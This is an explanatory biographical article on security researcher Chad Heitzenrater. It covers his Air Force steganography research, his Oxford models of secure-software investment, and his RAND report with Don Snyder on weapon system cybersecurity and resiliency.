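# Chad Heitzenrater: career and research, from the Air Force Research Laboratory and Oxford to RAND

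## Who is Chad Heitzenrater, and what does the public record show of the career?

Chad Heitzenrater is an American computer security researcher. Heitzenrater worked at the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford on how much to spend on building secure software, and later moved to RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. Heitzenrater's work there has dealt with the cybersecurity of weapon systems and how artificial intelligence may change cyber attack and defence.

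Heitzenrater's career is of interest mainly because he came to the debate over AI and cybersecurity after years as a government researcher, some of them spent studying what a defender gets for each dollar of security spending. Much of the debate is about a newer form of that problem, whether AI will lower the cost of attacks faster than the cost of defence.

### Vulnerabilities and the economics of security

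A vulnerability is a weakness in a system's design, code or configuration that an attacker can exploit. Heitzenrater's Oxford thesis, *Software Security Investment Modelling for Decision-Support* (2017), followed the usual division of software weaknesses into flaws (errors of design) and bugs (errors of implementation). A login system that sends passwords across a network unencrypted has a flaw, which even perfect coding will not fix. A program that fails to check the length of an input has a bug, which a programmer may be able to fix in a line or two. Software security specialists used the rule of thumb that each kind accounts for about half of all vulnerabilities.

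Other weaknesses appear only when an organisation puts a system together. Each component meets its specification, but an installation error or a mismatch between two products lets an attacker in. Heitzenrater used an existing term for these, "emergent faults", and accepted that careful development would not remove them, so organisations would still need firewalls, patching and other ordinary network defences.

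Secure software engineering means building security into software during requirements, design and coding, instead of adding it after release. This costs money early in a project, before anyone has attacked the software. Information security economics studies how costs and incentives shape security decisions, such as whether to spend that money. One problem it studies is that the people who could prevent a weakness are often not the people who suffer from it. For example, a software company saves money by skipping a security review, but its customers bear the loss when an attacker breaks in. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

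The field also deals with how much to spend on security. Suppose a breach would cost a firm $1 million, and a security product would cut the yearly chance of one from 10% to 6%. The firm's expected loss falls by $40,000 a year, so the product isn't worth buying if it costs more than that per year. But firms seldom have good figures for the loss or the two probabilities, and Heitzenrater cited this lack of accurate risk data as one reason standard risk analysis is hard to apply to software development.

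### The Air Force Research Laboratory

Heitzenrater worked in Rome, New York, in the Information Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the U.S. Air Force's research organisation. The directorate is the Air Force's leading research organisation for cyber technology and for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence, and has more than 1,216 military personnel, civilians and on-site contractors, according to *Colonel Greg E. Stevens*, AFRL's official biography of a director of the directorate. The laboratory's structure may have changed since Heitzenrater's time. Another official AFRL biography, *Erin N. Pettyjohn*, describes the head of an Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate, which has 3,000 employees and also covers information and cyber.

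The year Heitzenrater joined AFRL is undocumented, as are any degrees earned before Oxford. The published work begins in 2005 with steganography, a subject some way from economics. Steganography hides a message inside something innocuous, such as a photograph, so that outsiders don't notice it, whereas encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that one was sent. *New technology unveils hidden data in images*, a U.S. Air Force news story about the military uses of steganography, identifies Heitzenrater as a program manager in the Information Directorate's information and intelligence exploitation division. In a defence laboratory, that title usually goes with directing research projects as well as, or instead of, carrying them out. Heitzenrater told the reporter that steganography resembles cryptography in that recovering the hidden message takes the right password and the right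 algorithm.

The computer-science bibliography dblp lists two papers from 2005 that Chad Heitzenrater wrote alone. One is a two-page piece for a workshop on multimedia and security, giving "a government perspective" on hiding data in digital files. The other, *Characterization of Steganographic Algorithms Using Software Metrics*, is a full conference paper and is more relevant to Heitzenrater's later work.

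Researchers at the time compared data-hiding algorithms mostly by their output, for instance by how much they degraded the image. In the abstract held by SPIE, the optics and photonics society that published the paper, Heitzenrater objected that such benchmarks left out the constraints the surrounding system imposes on a program's size, speed and complexity. These constraints matter because a small device may be unable to run an algorithm that hides data well. The paper therefore borrowed two standard measures from software engineering. McCabe complexity counts the independent paths through a program. For a program drawn as a graph with *E* arrows, *N* nodes and *P* separate parts, it equals *E* − *N* + 2*P*, and every added "if" raises it by one. Halstead's measures start from the total number of operators and operands in the code and the number of distinct ones. The aim was to describe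 each algorithm independently of programming language and hardware, so that engineers could compare unlike algorithms on equal terms. Heitzenrater presented this as a first step, using simple and well-known metrics.

The next paper, from 2006, was about detecting hidden messages, which specialists call steganalysis. Heitzenrater wrote it with John Marsh, Timothy Knapik and Ephraim Lo. They targeted the most common hiding method in commercial programs, which stores the message in the colour values of an image. A 24-bit colour image stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Changing the last binary digit of a number, its least significant bit, shifts the colour by a single step, which no viewer will notice. An image of one million pixels has three million of these bits, enough for a file of about 375 kilobytes.

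The method leaves statistical traces. Entropy measures how unpredictable a bit is. If a bit is 1 with probability *p*, its entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is zero when the bit is certain and one when both values are equally likely. Conditional entropy measures how unpredictable the bit remains once some other bits are known. In a natural photograph, the low-order bits are noisy but often keep some relation to the rest of the picture. Overwriting them with a compressed file, which looks random, weakens that relation. Marsh and colleagues computed many such entropy figures for each image and gave them to a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to separate two classes. They chose which figures to use with a genetic algorithm, which tries combinations and recombines the more successful ones.

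They trained the classifier on as many as 34,000 images from a library of 40,000, half clean and half with data embedded by one of two programs, stegHide and Hide4PGP. The hidden files ranged from word-processing documents, which are fairly predictable, to compressed data. On images the classifier had not seen, its best results for these two known programs were above 98% correct identification and below 2% false positives, according to the SPIE abstract. False positives would matter most to an investigator, because nearly all the images on a seized computer are innocent. At a rate of 2%, a search through a million clean images would produce 20,000 false alarms.

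AFRL had a wider effort in this area. In December 2006, its Information Directorate described a Steganographic Intelligence group whose engineers were training staff of the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (*AFRL Engineers Collaborate With DoD Cyber Crimes Center*, 2006). The centre's forensic laboratory and research institute had adopted tools that the group developed. Heitzenrater's part in the group, if any, is unknown, but its work gives an idea of the setting, in which AFRL built detection methods and investigators used them on real computers.

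After 2006, dblp lists nothing under Heitzenrater's name until 2011. The gap shows little, because dblp does not cover internal government reports and a program manager's work often leads to papers by other people. In 2011 Heitzenrater, Scott Craver and Jana Dittmann edited the proceedings of an Association for Computing Machinery workshop on multimedia and security, held in Buffalo, New York. Heitzenrater then edited three volumes on media watermarking, security and forensics with Adnan Alattar and Nasir Memon, in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Watermarking, which is related to steganography, hides a mark in a file to identify the file or its owner.

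The three editors also chaired the last of these conferences, in San Francisco in February 2015. The front matter to the proceedings, *Media Watermarking, Security, and Forensics 2015* (Alattar, Memon and Heitzenrater, 2015), lists Alattar at the watermarking company Digimarc, Memon at the Polytechnic Institute of New York University and Heitzenrater at AFRL. The sessions covered topics from biometrics and retail watermarks to steganalysis and "counter forensics", which means defeating forensic tests. So ten years after the first papers, Heitzenrater was still a senior member of the community that studies hidden data, and still represented the Air Force there.

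### Oxford and the change of subject

Heitzenrater's first publication on the economics of security came four months later, in June 2015, when he and Andrew Simpson presented a paper on British statistics about cyber security breaches at the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, the field's conference. Simpson, of Oxford's Department of Computer Science, supervised his doctorate. The date Heitzenrater enrolled at Oxford is undocumented, but he had plainly begun his doctoral work by then.

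In the thesis, Heitzenrater listed eight publications from the doctoral research, all from 2015 and 2016 and all co-authored with Simpson, and a ninth paper still in preparation. Greg Taylor also co-authored a paper that used game theory to study deterrence in cyber security, Justin King-Lacroix one on applying economics to security engineering, and Rainer Böhme of the University of Innsbruck one that modelled investment in secure software. That model extends the Iterated Weakest Link model, which comes from the economics of security rather than software engineering.

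In another 2015 paper, not on the thesis list, Charles Kamhoua, Heitzenrater and four others used game theory to study how cloud computing users share information about cyber threats when one customer's weakness can expose another. The paper fits the new subject well enough. The dblp index lists no steganography papers by Heitzenrater after 2015, and everything under Heitzenrater's name in 2016 concerned the economics of security or of software development.

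Heitzenrater remained with the Air Force during this time. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) is the clearest evidence, as it lists Heitzenrater under both AFRL's Information Directorate in Rome and the Oxford department. Its first page also has an Air Force approval for public release, with a case number and the date 29 February 2016. U.S. defence organisations review their staff's technical papers before publication, and this approval means the reviewers found nothing to withhold.

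The thesis has a notice of the same kind, with a 2017 case number, and a statement that its views are the author's own and not necessarily those of the Air Force, the Department of Defense or the U.S. government. Alone, this would be slightly weaker evidence of employment, since the military also reviews research that it only funds. Together with the earlier 2016 paper, though, it suggests that Heitzenrater was likely still at AFRL when the doctorate ended. Heitzenrater also thanked coworkers separately from colleagues at Oxford.

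The thesis is dated Michaelmas Term 2017 (October to December), though Oxford may have conferred the degree later. Heitzenrater asked how economics could help explain why developers do or do not apply the principles of secure software. The thesis contains investment models that combine spending before and after a system's release, and a case study of a system then in development.

The University of Oxford's *Chad Heitzenrater* page lists three publications from 2016 but has no biography. Details of any earlier education would have to come from a CV or an official biography.

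### The move to RAND

RAND is a nonprofit American research organisation that studies public policy, much of it for the U.S. government. When RAND (2026) announced Jim Mitre as its new chief research officer, its president, Jason Matheny, spoke of "the essential role objective analysis plays in informing government decisions". Mitre had spent more than a decade in senior posts at the Department of Defense.

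RAND Project AIR FORCE, a division of RAND, is the Department of the Air Force's federally funded centre for studies and analyses. Such a centre is a private body with a long-term agreement to work for one government sponsor. The sponsor can give it sensitive information that an ordinary contractor would not get, and in return the centre must stay independent and free of conflicts of interest. Someone from AFRL would already know the customer, but AFRL develops technology, whereas Project AIR FORCE studies problems that the Air Force's leaders bring to it and usually produces a report with recommendations.

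Heitzenrater probably moved to RAND between late 2017 and March 2022. The thesis of late 2017 is the last document that points to AFRL, and in March 2022 the Air Force received a draft of a RAND report on the cybersecurity of weapon systems that Heitzenrater co-wrote. Since the research for such a report takes months, the move is more likely to have happened in 2021 or earlier than in 2022. Heitzenrater's job titles at RAND, and any changes in them, are unconfirmed.

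## What did the doctoral research show about paying for secure software?

Heitzenrater's doctoral models suggest that a little security spending before a software release can be worth more than much heavier spending afterwards. The size of the advantage depends heavily on assumptions, because there were few good records of what security work costs or how many attacks it prevents.

Organisations spend most of their security money on products that defend finished systems, such as firewalls and antivirus programs. Most vulnerabilities arise earlier, while developers design and write the software, and errors are much cheaper to fix then. In *The Days Before Zero Day*, Heitzenrater and colleagues cited a NASA survey of how the cost of fixing an error grows. An error that costs 1 unit to fix while engineers are writing the requirements costs 5 to 7 during design, 10 to 26 during coding, 50 to 177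 during testing and 100 to 1,000 once the system is in use. These figures are for software errors in general, and the cost of fixing security errors may grow differently.

Developers had long lists of recommended security activities, with little indication of how much to spend on each. Economists' models of security spending covered only the defence of finished systems. Heitzenrater wanted one model that covered spending both during development and on defending the finished system. The University of Oxford's *Chad Heitzenrater : Publications* lists six papers from 2016 on parts of this problem.

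### The Cyber Essentials study

Heitzenrater first studied spending on security after software is released. In a 2015 conference paper, which they updated for the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in December 2016, he and Simpson examined Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme from 2014 that sets out five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patching. They compared the cost of the controls with losses that businesses had reported in the government's Information Security Breaches Survey.

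In the 2014 survey, 60% of small businesses reported a malicious incident, malware accounted for 31% of the worst incidents, and the worst incident cost between £65,000 and £115,000. At the low end, the expected yearly loss from malware was 0.60 × 0.31 × £65,000, or £12,090. Adding attacks by outsiders brought the expected loss to between £21,060 and £37,260. Heitzenrater estimated that a typical firm suffered four such incidents a year, which gave a total of £84,240 to £149,040.

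On the cost side, Heitzenrater used published prices for equipment and software, and assumed that staff time made up 40% of the total.

For a business with one computer, the controls paid for themselves once yearly losses exceeded about £2,000. For a business with 249 computers, they cost more than they saved in all three years studied on the lower loss estimates, even if they were 99% effective. On the higher estimate for 2014, the controls were worth installing only above about 90% effectiveness, and worth maintaining only above about 64%. Real products may well fall short of that. Heitzenrater found published estimates of 60% for a firewall with its factory settings, 80% for one with a skilled administrator, and between 5% and 75% for antivirus software.

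Heitzenrater assumed that every incident cost as much as the worst one, which favours the controls, yet they still did poorly for larger firms. But the comparison between small and large firms is weak because the survey didn't give losses by exact firm size. The study therefore applied the same loss to a business with one computer as to one with 249, while the cost of the controls rose with every machine. A one-computer business is unlikely to lose £84,000 a year. The survey's averages are also unreliable because its respondents volunteered.

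Staff time was the largest single cost, though that follows from the assumed 40% share. Because this cost grew with every machine, Heitzenrater favoured automation and defences that protect a whole network. A maintained firewall was the best single purchase. Even on a generous reading, the controls did nothing about 15% of the worst incidents in 2014. Heitzenrater warned against using the study to justify spending nothing, since a firm also has legal duties and a reputation to protect.

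### The Gordon-Loeb model in two stages

For spending before release, Heitzenrater started from the best-known model in the field, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, *z* the spending, *S* the probability that remains after spending, and *L* the expected loss if an attack succeeds. Then

net benefit = (*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*

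Everything depends on how *S* falls as spending rises. Gordon and Loeb proposed two formulas, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is:

- *S*₁ = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β
- *S*₂ = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

The two formulas can give very different results. When α, β and *z* all equal 1 and *v* is 0.5, both reduce *v* to 0.25. If *v* is 0.99 instead, *S*₁ reduces it to 0.495, but *S*₂ only to 0.98, because squaring a number close to 1 barely changes it. With either formula, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Later researchers disputed whether that limit holds for other formulas.

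Heitzenrater's extension, Gordon-Loeb for Secure Software Engineering (GL-SSE), splits the spending into an early part *z*₁, before release, and a later part *z*₂. Some of the initial risk, δ, comes from errors in configuration that careful development can't prevent. Early spending reduces the rest according to *S*₁, with β = 1. The model then adds δ back, which gives the probability of a successful attack at release:

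*v*(release) = (*v* − δ) / (α₁*z*₁ + 1) + δ

Later spending reduces this figure according to *S*₂:

*v*(final) = *v*(release)^(α₂*z*₂ + 1)

The net benefit is (*v* − *v*(final)) × *L* − (*z*₁ + *z*₂).

Heitzenrater's main example has a loss of 100, *v* = 0.99, δ = 0.1, α₁ = 0.3837 and α₂ = 2.5. If the developer spends 5 early, the probability of a loss at release is 0.89 / 2.9185 + 0.1, or about 0.405. The best later spending is then about 2, which lowers the probability to 0.004. The expected loss falls from 99 to 0.4 and total spending is about 7, so the net benefit is about 91.6. The table compares this plan with others.

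| Plan | Early spending | Later spending | Probability at release | Final probability | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan with no early spending | 0 | 36.3 | 0.990 | 0.398 | 22.9 |
| Best plan with no later spending | 12.6 | 0 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 61.1 |
| Early spending of 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.405 | 0.004 | 91.6 |
| Heitzenrater's best plan | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.529 | 0.010 | 92.7 |

A firm that waits until after release to invest in security spends 36.3, close to the 37% ceiling, and still faces a 40% chance of a successful attack. Spending 5.3, split almost equally between the stages before and after release, cuts that chance to 1%.

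This contrast comes largely from the choice of *S*₂ and from the starting probability of 0.99. If *v* is 0.90 instead, later spending alone yields a net benefit of about 74 and the best mixture about 84, so early spending adds about 10 instead of 70. If *v* is exactly 1, no amount of spending after release reduces *S*₂. Heitzenrater noted that this agrees with the view among software security specialists that no product can make badly flawed software secure. But the formula guarantees the result, so it isn't independent evidence for their view.

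There is also little evidence for the values of α. Heitzenrater took α₁ from COSECMO, a model that estimates how much extra effort developers need to reach each level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. Heitzenrater assumed that the seven levels correspond to equal steps in the probability of a successful attack, and fitted *S*₁ to the result. For a program of a million lines, the correlation was 0.987, but this compares a smooth curve with a few points from another model, and neither is a measurement of actual attacks. Heitzenrater supported the use of *S*₂ after release with a study of computer viruses in email, but called the link tenuous.

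As a rough check, Heitzenrater looked at seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers used formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that software meets its specification. The original proof of correctness cost about $389,000 per thousand lines of code. That was roughly twice the efficient amount under the Gordon-Loeb model, but less than half the $1 million per thousand lines that an industry rule of thumb gives for conventional high-assurance software, which comes without such a proof.

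### An attacker who takes the cheapest way in

*The Days Before Zero Day*, which Heitzenrater and colleagues presented in June 2016, adds an attacker who makes choices, which GL-SSE lacks. Co-author Rainer Böhme had earlier developed the Iterated Weakest Link model with Tyler Moore. In that model, an attacker exploits the cheapest weakness, the defender responds, and the attacker moves on to the next cheapest. The extended version is called IWL-SSE.

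In the paper's example, the defender has an asset worth 1,000 that earns 50 per period, and 25 possible weaknesses. A successful attack takes 25 from the defender, so an attacker ignores any weakness that costs more than that to exploit. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost 15 and each further one to cost 1 more, so the eleventh costs 25. A defender who knew the true order of attack costs would protect eleven weaknesses, at a cost of 1 each per period. Real defenders don't know the order and may protect the wrong weaknesses. If they are very unsure, the model's best policy is to protect nothing at first and learn from attacks where the weaknesses are.

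Reviews of the design and tests of the code, both before release, help in two ways. They make the defender less uncertain, and they remove the easiest weaknesses, so that the cost of each successive attack rises more steeply. With *r* reviews that are 60% effective and *t* tests that are 30% effective, the step from one attack to the next becomes

Δ*x* = √(1 + 0.6*r* + 0.3*t*)

With 8 reviews and 24 tests, the step is √13, or about 3.6. The expected costs of attack are then 15, 18.6, 22.2 and 25.8, and only three weaknesses are worth exploiting. Heitzenrater gave these results, in which a review costs 3 and a test costs 1, plus small amounts for repairs:

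| Reviews | Tests | Remaining uncertainty | Cost before release | Weaknesses protected at release | Return per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (perfect knowledge) | 0 | 11 | 33.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 25.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 8.80 | 4.03 | 5 | 34.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.38 | 16.04 | 4 | 40.57 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.91 | 8.12 | 4 | 39.39 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.89 | 48.15 | 3 | 44.64 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.54 | 100.23 | 3 | 42.56 |

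One review and one test do better than perfect knowledge without any early work. Returns peak and then fall. 25 reviews and 25 tests cost twice as much as 8 reviews and 24 tests, but still leave three weaknesses worth attacking. This supports the title of a shorter paper by Heitzenrater and Simpson from November 2016, *Software Security Investment: The Right Amount of a Good Thing*, which summarised the model and the difficulties of building one.

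The model's treatment of uncertainty is questionable. It assumes that *r* reviews of effectiveness *e* remove a share *e*^(1/*r*) of the uncertainty about design flaws. Ten reviews, each 0.01% effective, would then remove 40% of it, whereas ten such reviews should remove about 0.1% if they are independent. The formula therefore overstates the benefit of repeating a nearly useless review. The model also relies on secure development making developers more certain about the vulnerabilities that remain, but Heitzenrater found no study confirming this.

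To isolate the value of the early work, Heitzenrater and colleagues defined the "return on secure software process" (ROSSP) as the return on security investment with early work minus the return without it. For 8 reviews and 24 tests, it is 44.6 − 33.5, or 11.1. This figure is cautious because the baseline is a defender with perfect knowledge. Against the uncertain defender in the table, the gain is 19.5. The example also assumes that the developer installs the software only once. A company that sells many copies would pay for the reviews once, and every customer would benefit.

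The measure also works for GL-SSE, where the return is the net benefit divided by total spending. Heitzenrater gave an example with early spending of 10, later spending of 25 and a loss of 100, and reported a ROSSP of 9.816. That figure is correct only for a loss of 1,000. With a loss of 100, the ROSSP is about 0.98, so early work still improves the return, but by a tenth as much.

### From a budget to a real project

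Two papers from August 2016 dealt with how developers decide what to build once they have a security budget. In *Misuse, Abuse, and Reuse*, Heitzenrater and Simpson took "misuse cases", short descriptions of how someone might attack a system, and added figures for the attacker's cost, chance of success and expected gain. A designer can use these figures to judge whether a proposed defence makes the attack unprofitable. In the other paper, they and Justin King-Lacroix weighed security against performance on a small wireless chip. If messages needed protection from tampering but not secrecy, leaving out encryption usually saved resources.

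In his 2015 paper on deterrence with Greg Taylor, Heitzenrater examined when a visible but weak security measure will put off a casual attacker. Suppose the measure costs a secure user *c* and an insecure user *C*, a successful attack costs the victim *l*, and attacks on secure users succeed with a small probability *p*. If *c*/*p* < *l* < *C*, only secure users find the measure worth adopting, so it separates the two groups. The attacker leaves the secure users alone if an attack costs the attacker at least *pl*. This kind of deterrence depends on easier targets being available elsewhere.

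Heitzenrater then tried the methods on "Project A", a program for displaying data about the use of people and equipment that was under development at a government research laboratory. It had about 18,000 lines of code and a first-phase budget of $700,000, and was due to become part of a $20 million system. The developers estimated that they had spent two person-weeks on security, which Heitzenrater valued at $32,560. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, the optimal spending on security was $34,950 if an attack was certain, and only $1,744 if its probability was 1%.

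The same model implied about $19,500 of further security spending for the second phase, while GL-SSE implied up to $86,440, about 11% of that phase's budget. The larger figure marks the point where early spending stops improving the return, so it is an upper limit and not an optimum.

The close match in the first phase is weaker evidence than it looks. Since α measures what each unit of spending achieves, its value must change with the unit, as Heitzenrater pointed out when discussing earlier work. But the case study used the same value, α = 0.5142, with spending in thousands of dollars in the Gordon-Loeb calculation and in hundreds of thousands in GL-SSE. If the Gordon-Loeb calculation had also used hundreds of thousands, its optimum for the first phase would have been about $174,000. The estimate of actual spending is also doubtful, because it equals two weeks of the whole project's budget,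 which is too much for two person-weeks unless the team had only one member.

After the exercise, the project increased its security spending and adopted a written security plan, but Heitzenrater could not tell whether the models led to these changes or whether any outside advice would have had the same effect. The game theory was burdensome and added little for such a conventional system. Gordon and Loeb had also assumed that losses would not be catastrophic and that the defender was indifferent to risk, and Heitzenrater acknowledged that neither assumption held for Project A.

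Heitzenrater acknowledged that the models assume developers finish one phase before starting the next, build a new, standalone system and repair every error correctly. Many modern teams work in short, overlapping cycles on existing code. The most efficient budget may also leave a system less secure than its owner needs, so Heitzenrater advised using the models to find a range of worthwhile spending instead of a single best figure.

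Some of the research Heitzenrater cited raises doubts about the approach. Jan Willemson had argued that there was no evidence that any of the proposed formulas matched a real fall in vulnerability. Stephan Neuhaus and Bernhard Plattner had studied fixes to Firefox and found that the rate of new vulnerabilities stayed level or rose, whereas a model with diminishing returns would predict a decline. Heitzenrater replied that spending before release may follow a different curve from spending afterwards. This is plausible, but only data from real projects could show that curve.

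Heitzenrater and Simpson set out a programme for such research in *A Case for the Economics of Secure Software Development* (September 2016). Heitzenrater also released the models' code publicly so that others could test different assumptions. The thesis left the most direct test for future work. That test would use the models to set a large project's budget in advance and then measure the results.

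## What did Heitzenrater work on for the Air Force at RAND?

Heitzenrater's main known work for the Air Force at RAND is a report with Don Snyder on protecting weapon systems from cyber attack. *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems* (Snyder and Heitzenrater, 2024) concluded that the Air Force relied too heavily on checking security after engineers had finished a design. Snyder and Heitzenrater wanted engineers to be responsible for security from the earliest research until the weapon's disposal. Heitzenrater also wrote a report on Air Force supply chains with eight co-authors.

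### A commission from the nuclear missile programme

The Air Force's Program Executive Officer for Strategic Systems, whose responsibilities include nuclear missiles, commissioned the weapons report as part of a 2022 RAND Project AIR FORCE project called "Algorithms to Support a Nuclear Unified Certification Strategy". The strategy is for the Sentinel, a nuclear missile that the Air Force is developing to replace the Minuteman III. A nuclear missile has to pass reviews of its cybersecurity, its system safety and its nuclear surety, which means preventing accidents with the weapon and any unauthorised use. These reviews overlap. For example, an attacker who could send the missile a false command would be a problem in all three. *On the Use of Digital Engineering Artifacts for Integrating Processes in Acquisition* (Snyder, Hastings and colleagues, 2024), a later report which Heitzenrater did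 not co-write, explains that the strategy is meant to consolidate the analysis behind the reviews.

The report that Heitzenrater co-wrote deals with Air Force weapons in general and contains no algorithms, despite the project's title. Its main audience is the program offices, the teams that manage each weapon's development and upkeep. Snyder and Heitzenrater reviewed military policy, academic research and commercial practice, and added their "personal assessments" of the Air Force's efforts. They shared the results with the Air Force in March 2022, so the 27-page report, which RAND published in 2024, describes Air Force practice as of early 2022.

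### How weapons differ from office computers

A technician can respond to malware on an office computer by disconnecting it, installing a standard security product and restarting it, but that seldom works for the computers inside a weapon. These computers run in real time, so a security program that slows a flight computer by a fraction of a second could be dangerous. Many use custom operating systems and software, for which no commercial security product exists. Any added equipment also has to fit within limits on weight and heat.

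The military does have one advantage with new weapons in that it can influence their design. When it buys a commercial product, it gets whatever flaws the manufacturer left in and can only add protection around them.

Snyder and Heitzenrater separated defensive measures, which keep attackers out, from cyber resiliency, a system's ability to keep doing its job during and after an attack. Passwords, monitoring and plans for responding to incidents are defensive. Resiliency depends mostly on the system's architecture, for instance on whether a single compromised computer can disable the whole weapon. They wanted both, but thought that the Department of Defense tended to take "cybersecurity" to mean only defence.

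They also argued that a weapon's security depends on its surroundings as well as its parts. A missile that was secure on delivery can become vulnerable even if no one alters it, because someone discovers a flaw in a component or an adversary develops a new technique. So they treated security as a risk to manage throughout a weapon's life, and doubted that a fixed list of requirements could capture it.

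### Designing a weapon to survive an attack

Much of the report's advice on design comes from safety engineering. Engineers traditionally listed the ways a system could fail and added backups or other protections. This becomes impractical for complex systems. A system of 100 parts, each of which either works or doesn't, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than a million trillion trillion. After the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, safety researchers developed methods in which engineers define the much smaller set of conditions the system must stay within, then design controls to keep it there. One such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, has a security version called STPA-Sec.

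Safety methods need some changes to work for security. An aircraft may have two hydraulic lines that run along different paths. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one flight in a million. But an identical backup computer offers little protection against an attacker, because it has the same flaws as the original. An attacker may also take control of a system while all its components are working perfectly.

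Snyder and Heitzenrater therefore recommended "cyber separability", an idea from *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis* (Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2022). Engineers first break the system into its functions and components, and identify those whose loss would endanger the mission or safety. They then give every computer element that supports a critical function at least one backup, different enough in design or configuration that the same attack is unlikely to disable both. For example, the two might use different types of processor.

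Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a way to disable a flight computer. With an identical backup, the chance of losing both is still about 10%. If the backup is equally hard to attack but its weaknesses are completely unrelated, the chance falls to 1%. Most real pairs would fall in between, since two different computers may still share a supplier, a software library or a technician's laptop. A useful standard would have to define how much difference is enough, and none existed when Snyder and Heitzenrater wrote. A second design also costs money and may add weight, and they did not estimate how often the protection would justify the added cost and weight.

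### The Risk Management Framework

The Department of Defense managed cyber risk mainly through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology created. Under the RMF, an organisation selects security controls for a system, such as access restrictions and activity logs. Assessors check the controls, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the system may operate.

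Snyder and Heitzenrater thought the RMF contained sound practices but that the department applied it badly. The framework suits commercial products, whose design the government can't change. The department used it in much the same way for weapons, so engineers designed a system first and assessors then tried to improve its security with controls. Controls added after the design won't remove a single point of failure from the architecture.

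The authors saw the same attitude in the department's paperwork and job titles. The technical experts who advised the approving official were called "security control assessors", not assessors of the system or its risks. Plans for resisting cyber attack went into a weapon's program protection plan instead of its systems engineering plan. A legal preference for commercial components, which save money, made the problem worse. Department policy had recently begun to require systems security engineering, which treats security as part of ordinary engineering design, but the authors found that it wasn't yet general practice in the Air Force and that engineers had little guidance on it.

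For design, Snyder and Heitzenrater mainly recommended that program plans and contracts include standards for cyber separability and the methods the department would use to judge a design's resiliency. A contractor would then know before starting work what it had to achieve and how the government would test it. However, they thought it was too early to issue the standards, because the methods were still changing and had no proven track record. They proposed that program offices first try out the methods with help from the Air Force Research Laboratory, while an Air Force organisation collected the lessons.

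They did not want the Air Force to wait for industry to develop the methods, partly because commercial firms often don't bear the consequences when their products' security fails. They treated this externality as a reason for the Air Force, as the customer, to pay for the research.

The Pentagon has since replaced the RMF with the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, introduced in September 2025. The first of its five phases, design, "embeds security from the outset", according to MeriTalk's *DOD unveils new cybersecurity risk management construct*. Pomerleau reported in *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* that the department called the old framework "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes", a criticism close to Snyder and Heitzenrater's. There is no sign that the RAND report influenced the change, and complaints about the RMF were common.

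The new process may not entirely satisfy Snyder and Heitzenrater. One of its principles is to reuse assessments across systems, according to the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense). Reuse saves work when two systems contain the same component. But if security depends on context, as they argued in the report, a component that passed in one weapon may still be unsafe in another.

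### Security after delivery

Once a weapon is in service, the wing, the Air Force unit that operates it, does much of the daily security work. By 2022, the Air Force had set up mission defense teams in its wings to monitor weapons for cyber attacks and defend them. Snyder and Heitzenrater found that these teams largely had to work out their own methods. Their most common tool, the Cyberspace Vulnerability Assessment/Hunter, was built for ordinary networks that use internet protocols. It was of little use for many of a weapon's specialised computers, so parts of the weapon went unmonitored. The teams also had to seek permission themselves to connect their tools, and a badly chosen tool could give an attacker a new way in.

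The program office sends aircraft mechanics approved test equipment and technical orders, which are manuals with exact procedures. A mechanic who thinks an order is wrong reports it through a "Form 22" process, and one whose problem the manual doesn't cover sends the program office a "107 request" for help. Mission defense teams had no equivalent. Policy also didn't generally require anyone to tell the program office about a cyber incident, so if one wing found a flaw in every aircraft of a type, the engineers best placed to fix it might never hear about it.

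Snyder and Heitzenrater proposed copying the maintenance system. Program offices would supply approved monitoring tools made for each weapon, along with technical orders for using them. Wings would report incidents and any abnormal behaviour back to the program office, which would direct and approve every change to the weapon's configuration. Each weapon's management plan would also cover how the Air Force would keep the weapon secure in service and during disposal.

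One weakness of the comparison with maintenance is that attackers, unlike worn parts, change their behaviour to get around procedures. A team under attack may also have no time to wait for a distant office to approve a change. The proposed system would need to let teams act in an emergency, but Snyder and Heitzenrater didn't discuss how much freedom to allow them.

The advice on sustainment matters most for weapons already in service, because their basic design is hard to change. In December 2026, Bernstein reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defence leaders were still working to secure legacy hardware.

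### How strong is the evidence?

The report explicitly draws on Heitzenrater's doctorate once, where Snyder and Heitzenrater cite his thesis as the only source for their claim that managing security in a coordinated way during design is more efficient and gives a better overall return on investment. The thesis is fairly weak support for a claim about weapons, because its models used largely assumed values and some of them left out catastrophic losses, which are a central concern with a nuclear missile.

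Another reason for early work, besides the thesis, is that engineers settle a weapon's architecture early, and changing it later is expensive or impossible. If one computer controls every critical function, a software update can't add a second one. Some problems are therefore best dealt with during design, but this doesn't establish how much the Air Force should spend on them.

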